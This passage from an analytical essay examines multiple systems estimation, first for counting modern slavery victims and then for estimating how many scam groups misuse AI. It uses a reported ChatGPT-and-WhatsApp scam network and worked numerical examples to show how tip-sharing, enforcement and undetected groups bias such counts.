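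Silverman's later work supports part of the criticism. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), he reanalysed the British data with several methods. Most models gave answers close to the original, but two established alternatives put the total at about 22,000 or 23,000 when he used five lists. When he left out the public's reports, both estimates fell to around 12,000. His new method gave 12,300, with an interval of about 11,000 to 14,000. Estimates from Dutch data were less stable. Merging the two smallest of six lists raised one estimate from 60,300 to 146,000, although the victims on the lists were the same. Silverman still recommends the approach, but writes that it is "not a panacea".

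Binette and Steorts tested such methods against known totals. British councils had 94 potential victims on their list, and 40 of those were also on at least one other list. The researchers left out the other 54, estimated the total from the overlaps among the 40, and compared the result with 94. They repeated this with other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The estimates tended to be close to the true totals, and the intervals from one method contained the true total about 90 percent of the time.

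That is encouraging, but everyone in the test was on at least one official list, so the test can't show how well the method counts people whom no organisation has ever met. Binette and Steorts also calculate that moderate differences in how easy people are to find can make an estimate half the true number, and that using more than three lists barely helps.

The rough size of the British estimate therefore seems more trustworthy than its range. A total of around 12,000 fits most of the analyses, but a total nearly twice as large is hard to rule out. Researchers who reviewed the available methods write in Policing Insight that multiple systems estimation is still among the best, and that Britain needs a new estimate because many more offences now count as modern slavery.

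### A scam operation on ChatGPT and WhatsApp

For AI misuse, one list could be the scam groups an AI provider has banned, and the other could come from a messaging service where scammers contact their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that would belong on both. Its members, who probably worked in or around Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT to invent romantic partners and investment experts, forge passports and legal notices, and translate messages to their targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. Judging from their conversations, they may have been in contact with hundreds of people. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, so some of the scammers may have been trafficked themselves.

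OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. This sharing is good for potential victims, but it breaks the assumption that the lists are independent. If OpenAI finds a group because it is already on WhatsApp's list, the match is weak evidence of what share of all such groups WhatsApp has found.

OpenAI doesn't report how many accounts were involved in this network or in its scam cases overall, so the size of the effect is unknown. The earlier example shows how large it could be. Suppose there are 2,000 scam groups, with 400 on WhatsApp's list, 150 on OpenAI's and 30 on both. WhatsApp then sends OpenAI tips about 70 of the groups on its list, and OpenAI finds and bans all 70, including ten it would have found without help.

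| | WhatsApp's list | OpenAI's list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 400 | 150 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Tips, with all cases counted | 400 | 210 | 90 | 933 |
| Tips, without the cases that began with one | 400 | 140 | 20 | 2,800 |

The tips cut the estimate by more than half, although the number of scam groups is the same and the companies still know of 520 in total. A reader could easily conclude that the companies had found most of the groups, when they had found about a quarter.

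Leaving out every case that began with a tip makes the estimate too high, because it also removes the ten groups that OpenAI would have found anyway. The companies could fix this without holding back any warnings by recording, for each tip, whether OpenAI's own systems had already flagged the group or later flagged it without using the tip.

Enforcement can also make the overlap too small. If OpenAI bans a group and the group gives up before WhatsApp notices it, the group never reaches the second list, and the estimate comes out too high. The estimate is also too high if the two lists cover different people. Suppose two AI providers each catch 20 percent of the scam groups on their own service. Of 2,000 groups, 900 use only the first provider, 900 use only the second, and 200 use both. Each provider lists 220 groups, but only about eight are on both lists, which gives an estimate of 6,050.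 Some operators use several models, but using the method would require knowing how many.

WhatsApp's list has a related problem, since many of the scammers on it may never have used AI. WhatsApp has only limited access to their messages and generally can't tell who wrote them. At best, the two lists would give an estimate of how many groups use both ChatGPT and WhatsApp, which is a narrower figure than the number of scammers who use AI.

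Groups that evade both companies are the hardest to account for. Whitehead and colleagues make this point about traffickers, noting that careless ones are known to several agencies while competent ones may be known to none. Suppose another 3,000 scam groups run downloaded models and contact their targets through services that neither company monitors. The lists still contain 400 and 150 groups, with 30 on both, so the estimate stays at 2,000 when the true number is 5,000. Their victims could still tell an interviewer about the money they lost, but not which model wrote the messages.
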